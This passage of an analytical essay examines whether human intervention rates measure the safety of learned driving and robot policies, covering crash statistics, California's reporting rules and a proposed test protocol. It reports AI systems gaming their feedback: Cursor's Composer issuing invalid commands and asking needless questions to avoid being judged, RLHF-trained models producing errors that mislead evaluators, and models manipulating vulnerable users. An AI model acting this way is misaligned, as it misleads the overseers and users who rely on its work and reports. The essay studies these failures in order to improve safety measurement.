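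Lastly, actual harm would have to have little influence on the training. If every uncaught hazard led to a crash, and a crash counted as much as an intervention, the total penalty would rise from 3 to 3.7 per 1,000 miles, and the training would discourage the change. A company would also notice a crash every 300 miles. But most hazards end harmlessly. If only one uncaught hazard in 1,000 leads to a crash, then over 100,000 test miles interventions fall from 195 to about 37, while expected crashes rise from 0.1 to 0.33. A test of the changed policy would have a 72 per cent chance of ending without a crash. To discourage the change, the reward would have to penalise a crash about 700 times as heavily as an intervention, and the policy would rarely experience a crash to learn from.

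*RLIF* comes with a mathematical guarantee that seems to exclude this outcome. Luo and colleagues model a supervisor who compares the policy's action with their own, using a value function $Q$ that scores the long-run results of each action. The supervisor intervenes with probability $\beta$ if

$$Q(s, a_{\text{human}}) > Q(s, a_{\text{policy}}) + \delta$$

and with probability $1-\beta$ otherwise, where $s$ is the current situation and $\delta$ is a margin of tolerance. They prove that the resulting policy can't be much worse than the supervisor's own, or than the reference policy that $Q$ describes. The proof assumes that $Q$ scores actions by the true reward. If the supervisor can't see a hazard, $Q$ leaves it out and the guarantee no longer holds. Luo and colleagues typically set $\beta$ to about 0.95, so a hazard that $Q$ includes would trigger an intervention 95 per cent of the time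 and one that it leaves out 5 per cent of the time, as in the example.

Their simulations confirm that the supervisor's judgement matters, because the trained policies got worse when $Q$ was less accurate. On a task in which a robot hand rotates a pen, policies averaged 78 per cent success with interventions timed by $Q$ and 35 per cent with interventions at random moments. But random timing makes the signal noisy, which slows learning in general. A consistent blind spot is a different problem, because the policy can still get excellent results on everything the supervisor notices.

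### Coding assistants trained on users' reactions

Some of the best-documented cases of a policy gaming human corrections come from software. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI models, trains those models on what users accept, reject or complain about.

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, describe a model that suggests the programmer's next edit. In their simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for making a suggestion is

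$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

so the model should stay silent when $p$ is below 25 per cent. The new model made 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If both figures are relative to the old model, users accepted about as many suggestions as before, since $0.79 \times 1.28$ is 1.01. Nearly all of the improvement came from leaving out suggestions that users would have rejected.

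Cursor wanted its model to suggest nothing when it was likely to be wrong, because bad suggestions distract programmers. A missing suggestion does little harm in an editor, but a car that does nothing when it is likely to make a mistake blocks the road, so the same improvement in the rate would be less welcome.

In other cases, models stopped doing their job in ways that Cursor didn't want. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes the training of Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. Cursor released new versions to real users, turned their responses into rewards, and could ship an improved version every five hours. The title of AI Beat's March 2026 article on the account, *the agent learns to dodge*, sums up what happened.

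Composer has to issue commands in a fixed format to act on a user's files. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid commands from the training data. Composer then learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because a discarded example never brought a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

Composer also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. A good assistant sometimes asks questions, so no single question would have looked wrong. But the reward never favoured going back to editing, and the share of responses that contained edits fell steeply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward.

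Robot training has similar loopholes. Kendall and colleagues' safety driver could undo an episode that ended for a reason other than bad driving, such as another car needing the road. That is sensible, and a person decides when it applies. But if a software rule decided instead, a policy might learn to end its bad episodes in ways that triggered the rule.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when the users are real. A model that cheats in a simulated test gets a higher score, but real people trying to finish their work complain, and their complaints serve as bug reports. The researchers also say that if the reward truly captures what users want, increasing it makes the model better by definition.

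The argument depends mostly on that "if". Users could easily notice both of Composer's tricks, because they didn't get the work they had asked for. But one of Cursor's measures is how often an edit stays in the user's code, and an edit with a subtle bug stays there too if the user hasn't found the bug. The Composer cases are therefore strong evidence that models learn to avoid being judged, but they don't test whether models learn to make errors that people overlook.

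### Models that became harder to judge

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this directly. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model to produce outputs that people rate highly, usually with a second model that predicts the ratings. The team trained small language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. For each task, people then judged 250 outputs from before the training and 250 from after it, with three minutes for each answer and ten for each program.

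Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the outputs were hardly more often correct. The evaluators had become worse at spotting errors. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, evaluators recognised the following shares of the wrong outputs:

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on judgements of similar answers | 59.0% | 34.9% |
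| Questions, reward based on general user preferences | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 70.4% | 52.1% |

These shares are analogous to the share of hazards that a supervisor catches. The total number of errors stayed roughly the same, but more of them were hidden.

In the programming task, people usually checked a program by running a few simple tests, so the team rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, even incorrect programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators looked for first. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the evaluator's own tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original model's program.

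The evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds on average, compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so a lack of effort doesn't explain why they were misled. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on true correctness, the models became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, made errors harder to spot.

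The models were small by today's standards and the evaluators had little time, but later studies found related problems in other settings. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams and Carroll (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of the users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else. This would hardly change an average over all users. The equivalent in a car would be a policy that took more risks with inattentive supervisors, though nobody has reported one.

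In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80 per cent. In a marketplace scenario, it also increased all four kinds of misleading language the study measured, including vague wording and unverified claims. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which biases in people's preferences make a model agree too much with users after training.

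How well this carries over to cars and robots is uncertain. A language model can affect a reader's judgement directly through what it writes, whereas a car mostly can't persuade its supervisor. But Wen and colleagues' programs misled people without any persuasion, because they only had to pass the checks that people made. A driving policy can likewise avoid the jerks and drifts that its supervisor reacts to and still be unsafe.

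### The missing experiment in robotics

No published study appears to have tested whether training a robot to avoid interventions increases the hazards that its supervisor can't see. *AI Finds A Way* recounts the nearest case, an older experiment in which a robot claw was trained to grasp objects from human judgements. The person judging it saw only one camera angle, and the claw learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be holding the object. The person couldn't see the error, but the claw was trained on approval rather than on avoiding interventions, and the only consequence was a failed grasp.

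Training under intervention can work very well if the supervisor recognises every danger. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a person oversaw a learning agent in Atari games for four hours and blocked catastrophic actions. A second model then learned to imitate the person's decisions and took over the blocking. When the catastrophes were simple, the system prevented all of them, and the agent learned as well as before. *Trial without Error* concludes that the method would need too much human labour in more complex environments. A model that imitates a supervisor will presumably also miss the dangers that the supervisor misses.

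A direct test would be fairly cheap. Researchers could run it in a simulator that records every hazard, whether or not the operator can see it:

1. Give a simulated arm a task with two equally harmful hazards. It might swing towards a person in full view of the camera, or press too hard on something behind a box.
2. Start with one policy and train three sets of copies. The first gets only a task reward. The second also gets a penalty for interventions, and the third gets a penalty for the hazards that the simulator records.
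3. Let each trained policy run alone for thousands of episodes and count both kinds of hazard.
4. Have new operators supervise the same policies, and compare their intervention rates with the true hazard rates.

If hidden hazards increased only in the copies with the intervention penalty, the trade in the invented example would be shown to happen in practice. If they fell along with the visible ones, the intervention rate would have held up as a measure of safety under a hard test. The third set would show whether the arm could have learned the task without either hazard. Ten training runs for each of the three sets would need about 22 hours of supervision if each run lasted 45 minutes, the time Iavorskaia and colleagues allowed for most of their tasks.

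### Do current practices prevent the problem?

Most recent robotics papers report task success as well as interventions, and they usually measure success in separate episodes after training. Measuring success catches policies that stall or avoid the task, because a robot that does nothing fails. But it reveals hidden hazards only if the definition of success covers them. Iavorskaia and colleagues' robot had to insert a lid into an opening one edge at a time. Pushing the lid straight through could damage the parts, so they counted it as a failure even though the lid would end up in place.

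The number of episodes also limits what we can learn from success rates. *UniIntervene* tested each final policy in 20 episodes per task. Even if a serious hazard occurred in none of them, its true rate could still be as high as one episode in seven.

Another safeguard is to have people who took no part in the training supervise the final policy. The policy may have adapted to one operator's habits, and Ai and colleagues found that operators differ a great deal. But new supervisors often miss the same faults as the old ones. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had not provided the training signal, and the training had never used the tests they wrote. In the three experiments, 71 to 90 per cent of the evaluators still made more errors after the model had been trained.

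Some methods don't penalise interventions. Teegavarapu and colleagues use a bonus instead, which creates the opposite risk that the policy learns to provoke interventions. This could happen because ordinary reinforcement learning passes part of a reward's value back to the actions that led to it. To prevent this, they train two critics, which are networks that estimate how good an action is. One uses only the task reward. The other includes the bonus and guides the policy, but it takes its estimates of future value from the first, so the bonus can't spread to earlier steps. In tests on a real robot arm, the method needed almost 30 per cent less human effort than the alternatives and had higher success rates. The policy loses nothing when a person steps in, so it has no direct incentive to hide its errors. A team that compares methods by human effort still favours whichever gets the fewest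 interventions, but that pressure is much weaker than a penalty at every takeover.

*GAINS* (2026) addresses inconsistent supervisors. It predicts the whole range of results an action might have and explores by choosing actions whose worst results are least bad, which reduced unsafe exploration in its experiments. This makes the policy more cautious about hazards that supervisors sometimes catch. A hazard doesn't appear in the predicted results if no supervisor ever reacts to it and the task reward doesn't reflect it either.

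The same gap can exist without any penalty for interventions. Zhao and colleagues' robots earn 10 points for completing a task and lose 0.05 for each step before that, which rewards speed. The policy must also stay close to the average human correction, with more freedom where corrections vary. If rushing creates a hazard, these corrections will pull the policy away from it only if operators can see it; otherwise, nothing counters the reward for speed.

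## What would measure a policy's safety better?

The most direct measure of unsupervised risk is how often a fleet harms people when nobody in the car can take over. With no takeovers, researchers don't have to guess what each one prevented. But a company can collect this evidence only by exposing the public to the policy, and serious crashes are so rare that estimating their rate takes an enormous number of miles.

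### How many miles a crash rate needs

Suppose a policy has some kind of crash at a true rate of $r$ per mile, and what happens in one mile doesn't affect the next. The chance of driving $n$ miles without such a crash is

$$(1-r)^n \approx e^{-rn}$$

This chance drops to 5 per cent when $rn = \ln 20 \approx 3$, or

$$r \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If the true rate were higher than $3/n$, the chance of a clean record over $n$ miles would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians therefore call $3/n$ the 95 per cent upper confidence bound.

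In 2016 the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this reasoning to road deaths. The US rate in 2013 was about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it is at least as safe as human drivers. A fleet that is 20 per cent safer than human drivers would still have some deaths, and would need about 5 billion miles to show that it is better, according to a RAND figure quoted by Zhao and colleagues.

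### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless cars had covered more than 270 million miles by the end of June 2026. In September, Waymo compared them with human drivers in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco, counting crashes regardless of fault. Its cars had 82 per cent fewer crashes with an injury (841 fewer) and 95 per cent fewer with a serious injury or worse.

These figures imply that human drivers would have had about 1,026 injury crashes over the same distance, while Waymo had about 185. Serious-injury crashes are much rarer. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports 45 fewer of them over the 220 million miles to March 2026, which implies about 48 expected crashes and three actual ones. Allowing only for chance, the true reduction with so few events could be anywhere from about 82 to 99 per cent,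 which is large even at the low end.

Working backwards from Waymo's reductions also gives the human crash rates, and so the distance a new fleet would have to drive without an event to match them:

| Event | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
|---|---|---|
| Crash with any injury | 3.8 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.7 | 1.8 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or worse | 0.22 | 14 million |
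| Death | 0.011 | 275 million |

The first three rates are for the areas where Waymo operates and the last is RAND's national figure, so they aren't strictly comparable. Still, a company can measure its injury rate several hundred times sooner than its death rate.

Even Waymo hasn't driven enough miles to show whether its cars have a different death rate from human drivers. At the 2013 national rate, human drivers would have about three deaths in 270 million miles. The California State Assembly counts two deaths in crashes that all autonomous vehicle companies together have reported to the federal regulator since 2021. Whether Waymo's cars were in both of the fatal crashes or neither, the difference from the human rate could be due to chance.

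Waymo made the comparison itself, but outsiders can check parts of it. Quartz (2026) reports that the research has passed peer review and that the fleet's crash data go to federal safety authorities. It also reports analysts' reservations, including that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Waymo uses human benchmarks for surface streets, so its results don't cover freeways. Crash rates also omit some kinds of harm, since a car that delays an ambulance may cause a death without crashing. Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, summarises a CNN investigation that found disruptions to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

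A crash rate is harder to manipulate than a takeover rate because a crash leaves damage and usually involves someone outside the company. A company can still look safer by choosing easy streets, unless its rate is compared with that of human drivers on the same streets. The rate also averages over years of software versions, and the current version may have driven only a small part of the total miles.

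### Using evidence from before the road test

The $3/n$ rule doesn't use anything engineers knew before testing. A car with a simple, well-verified emergency system behind its learned policy gets the same bound as a car without one, for the same $n$. Bayesian statistics can include such knowledge, but the usual method requires a probability for every possible crash rate. Nobody can justify all those probabilities, which strongly affect the answer when crashes are rare.

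Conservative Bayesian inference, which Zhao and colleagues adapted to autonomous vehicles, asks for much less:

1. Set an engineering goal $\varepsilon$, such as a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers.
2. State the confidence $\theta$, before any road testing, that the car meets this goal.
3. Among all the probability distributions that fit these statements, find the one that makes the car look worst after the miles it has driven.
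4. Use that distribution to calculate the confidence that the car's rate is below the required limit $p$.

If the car has had no deaths, the worst case puts probability $\theta$ on a rate exactly at the goal and the rest on a rate barely above the limit. The confidence after $n$ miles is then

$$c = \frac{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n}}{\theta e^{-\varepsilon n} + (1-\theta)e^{-pn}}$$

and solving for the distance gives

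$$n = \frac{1}{p-\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{c\,(1-\theta)}{(1-c)\,\theta}$$

A company that starts with $\theta$ at 90 per cent needs 69 million miles without a death to reach 95 per cent confidence that the car is as safe as human drivers. If $\theta$ starts at 10 per cent, it needs 476 million. At 50 per cent the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as RAND's answer.

The result depends heavily on $\theta$, and a company could exaggerate $\theta$. If $\theta$ is 95 per cent, the formula requires no driving at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing $\theta$ on what fraction of similar past systems that passed similar checks turned out to be free of safety faults. Learned policies have little such history, and engineers can't yet prove that their design is correct. The strongest argument for a high $\theta$ therefore comes from simpler safety systems that can stop the car when the policy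 fails.

The method also handles updates, which matter for a policy that engineers keep retraining. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are 99 per cent sure that the new version is no worse, it needs about 19 million more death-free miles to support the same claim. If they are only 80 per cent sure, it needs about 170 million. That is more than the old version needed from scratch, because believing the new version is no worse than the old one is a weaker starting point than being directly confident that it meets the goal. At the 4 million miles a week that Alvarez reports for Waymo, those distances would take about five weeks and ten months, respectively.

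Few companies can drive that far before launch. According to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), an ordinary-sized vehicle must complete 50,000 test miles at each phase before moving to the next. By the $3/n$ rule, 50,000 miles without an injury crash shows only that the injury-crash rate is below 60 per million miles, about 16 times the human rate in Waymo's areas. Most of the assurance that the vehicle is safe therefore has to come from the safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence from design and testing, which the DMV also requires.

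### California's new measures

The measures that replaced California's disengagement reports count events that are more common than serious crashes. The State Assembly's paper and the California DMV's *Express Terms*, a draft of the rules, define them as follows:

| Measure | What counts | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over in response to a malfunction that prevents the system from driving reliably | Tests with a driver and commercial service |
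| Hard braking | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 miles an hour or more | Tests only |
| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane, can't continue, and someone has to retrieve it or drive it, on the spot or remotely | Driverless tests and commercial service |
| Notice of noncompliance | A police officer sees an alleged traffic violation by a car in autonomous mode | Tests and commercial service |
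| Miles travelled | Miles driven in autonomous mode each month | Tests and commercial service |

System failures are the closest to the old disengagements. Companies must report them whatever their simulations predict, so they can't leave out cases that look harmless, as Waymo did in 2016. But the company still decides whether a takeover was a response to a system failure. Suppose a car heads for a cyclist it hasn't recognised, and the driver brakes. Every component is working and the software has raised no alarm. The company could report a malfunction, since the definition includes degraded performance, or it could treat the event as a misjudgement by a working system and leave it out. The old rule clearly covered this takeover, because it was needed for safety. Learned policies make many dangerous errors of this kind, so the new measure could omit the takeovers that reveal most about the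 policy.

Sensors can record hard braking without anyone judging whether it was necessary. But the count includes good emergency stops and omits cases where a car fails to brake for a pedestrian. A company could also lower the count by limiting its cars' braking to 4.9 metres per second squared. From 35 miles an hour, a car braking at that rate needs about 25 metres to stop, while one braking at 8 metres per second squared needs about 15. The speed threshold excludes many residential streets, and if a test driver brakes first, the automated system may never produce a reportable event.

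Immobilisation reports deal with driverless cars stopping dead in traffic. Companies must state how long the car was stopped and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or stood on railway tracks. A car that waits in the lane for remote advice and then drives on doesn't seem to meet the definition, however long it waits. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped on the roads because the traffic signals were out. The State Assembly gives this as an example of immobilisation but adds that the cars completed their trips, so it is unclear how many would have met the definition.

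Police officers issue notices of noncompliance, so the company has no say in whether it receives one. The company must send each notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as urgent. The number of notices depends on where the police are and what they notice, so it can't be used to calculate a reliable rate of violations.

Companies report miles by vehicle and type of permit. The draft requires coordinates for failures, immobilisations and hard braking, but not a breakdown of miles by type of road. Readers will know where these events happened but not how much the cars drove there. The disengagement form had the same weakness.

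### Help from a distance

A driverless car may still depend on remote workers. The old rule didn't count their advice as a disengagement, and none of the new measures counts requests for help that succeed. Removing the person from the driver's seat can therefore take many interventions out of the public record.

In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey asked Aurora, May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox how often this happens. All seven refused to disclose it, according to his office. Gadget Review's *Robotaxi Companies Refuse To Say How Often* adds that Waymo claimed to have "materially reduced" requests for help but gave no figures.

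The number of remote staff is the best available clue to how often cars get help. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). If each worker helps one car at a time, at most 2.3 per cent of the fleet can be getting help at once, or an average of 1.4 minutes per car per hour. If a typical request took half a minute, an invented figure, the workers could handle up to about three requests per car per hour. The true number could be far lower, since the workers may spend most of their time waiting.

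Markey's office argues that the secrecy raises questions about how autonomous the cars are. That is a fair objection to the companies' advertising, but frequent requests for help don't by themselves make a car dangerous. A car that stops safely and requests help with a blocked lane may be safer than one that proceeds without it. The more serious danger comes from situations in which the car needs help but doesn't request it, and a count of requests leaves these out.

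Remote help can also introduce errors. All seven companies claimed their cars would ignore dangerous advice, but Senator Markey's office says an NTSB investigation of an incident involving a Waymo car casts doubt on this. Waymo told Markey that it doesn't drive its cars remotely. According to Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026), some American staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour to clear a lane, but Waymo said they had never done so in its US on-road operations.

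Crash rates include the effects of remote staff's help, good and bad, so they measure the policy and the staff together. That is the right measure for passengers as long as the staffing stays the same. To judge whether a company could safely cut its remote staff, a regulator would also need to know how often and why cars request help, how long they wait for it, and how often the advice is wrong.

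### The freeway order of November 2026

On 11 November 2026, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways because of particular incidents, not because any published rate had crossed a threshold. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, and an officer swerved in front of it to slow it down (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

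Waymo knew about the problem with construction zones before the November incidents. It paused freeway rides in May after similar incidents. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars, according to *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026), and its recall report described more than a dozen entries into closed freeway work zones. It later resumed freeway service. A DMV spokesperson told KQED, in *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, that the November incidents came after these restrictions and corrections, and that the cars had entered zones where people were working.

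Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions on Route 101. This didn't rule out an "imminent hazard", which *Express Terms* defines as a condition with a substantial likelihood of severe injury if operations continue while the department investigates. Waymo called the episodes largely isolated, but they recurred after a recall, which was good evidence that the fix hadn't worked.

The order shows that a good average can leave out a serious problem. It is consistent with Waymo's crash statistics, which compare driving on surface streets, because a policy can be much safer than people there and still have a dangerous fault on freeways. California's new measures might also have missed the fault. A car that drives smoothly into a work zone may not brake hard or get stuck, and with no test driver on board there is no takeover to report. Only a police officer's notice would clearly cover the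 fault, if an officer saw it.

A more useful measure would divide entries by the number of work zones the cars encountered. By the $3/n$ rule, 300 encounters without an entry show that the rate is below 1 per cent, and 3,000 show that it is below 0.1 per cent. If the fleet had 1,000 such encounters a month, the first limit would still allow 10 entries a month and the second would allow one. Waymo could stage many of the encounters on a closed course if it varied the cones, signs and lighting so that the policy couldn't succeed by learning one layout.

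The DMV used a power it gained in April to restrict part of a company's operations. Waymo's cars can still drive on surface streets, and *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo will keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist on board. Waymo also paused driverless freeway service in its other markets.

### A protocol for research papers

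A robotics team can do something that a car company mostly can't, which is to let a policy fail thousands of times without hurting anyone. A paper that claims a policy has become safer could follow this protocol:

1. Freeze each policy before testing it. Choose a measure of harm, such as contact with a dummy hand, that has played no part in training or in choosing between versions.
2. Run all the policies on the same tasks from the same starting positions, in random order.
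3. Let each policy run without supervision where failure is harmless, such as in a simulator or with soft objects and a force-limited arm. Count every harmful event.
4. Run the policies again under supervisors who took no part in the training and don't know which policy they are watching.
5. Plant occasional faults of several types in the supervised runs, and record what share of each type the supervisors catch.
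6. Ask graders, who also don't know which policy was running, to rate each takeover and missed hazard from the recordings, from a nuisance to a likely severe injury.
7. Publish the number of events and attempts as well as the rates.

The third step measures unsupervised risk directly, and the amount of data is manageable. To show that a policy causes harm in fewer than one attempt in 1,000, a team needs about 3,000 attempts without a harmful event, which would take 50 hours of robot time at one minute each. A team that was already 90 per cent confident that the rate was below one in 10,000 could use conservative Bayesian inference to show the same limit with about 830 such attempts, or 14 hours.

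The supervised runs test whether takeovers can replace unsupervised trials. The team can use the takeovers that prevented harm and the share of planted faults that supervisors caught to estimate how many harmful events the policy would cause unsupervised, then compare that estimate with the harm observed in the unsupervised runs. If the two match for several policies, this method becomes more credible for tasks too dangerous to run unsupervised. If they don't, supervisors are probably missing a type of hazard that nobody planted.

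Teams could game parts of this too, for example by planting only obvious faults, which would make the supervisors look better and the policy look safer than they are. To prevent this, another group could choose the faults and change them for each study so that no policy trains on them. Supervisors may still recognise a policy by the way it moves, and a soft object won't reproduce everything that happens when an arm hits a person.

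Some robotics teams already use preset starting positions, test finished policies without human takeovers, or deliberately introduce failures. Measuring harm separately would add little work in a simulator that already records every contact.

### What the intervention rate is still good for

The intervention rate is a good measure of how much human work a policy needs. An unneeded takeover occupies the operator just as much as a needed one, so both should count. If each robot needs a person 10 per cent of the time, one operator could in principle look after ten, but requests will sometimes coincide. Even with five such robots, if they need help independently, two or more will need it at once about 8 per cent of the time. For measuring workload, the share of time under human control is more useful than the number of takeovers. Researchers should also include the time people spend watching,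 which may be most of the labour.

Takeovers are also one of the best ways to find faults, because they point engineers to particular moments in hours of recordings. For this purpose, the rate matters less than what happened each time. If one of Waymo's specialists takes over as a car heads for a closed lane, that event deserves attention even if the car has driven 100,000 miles since the last one. Engineers looking for faults should encourage drivers to take over early, and managers shouldn't set targets for the number of takeovers. A team can use the same log to measure workload and find faults, as long as nobody's bonus or permit depends on recording few takeovers.
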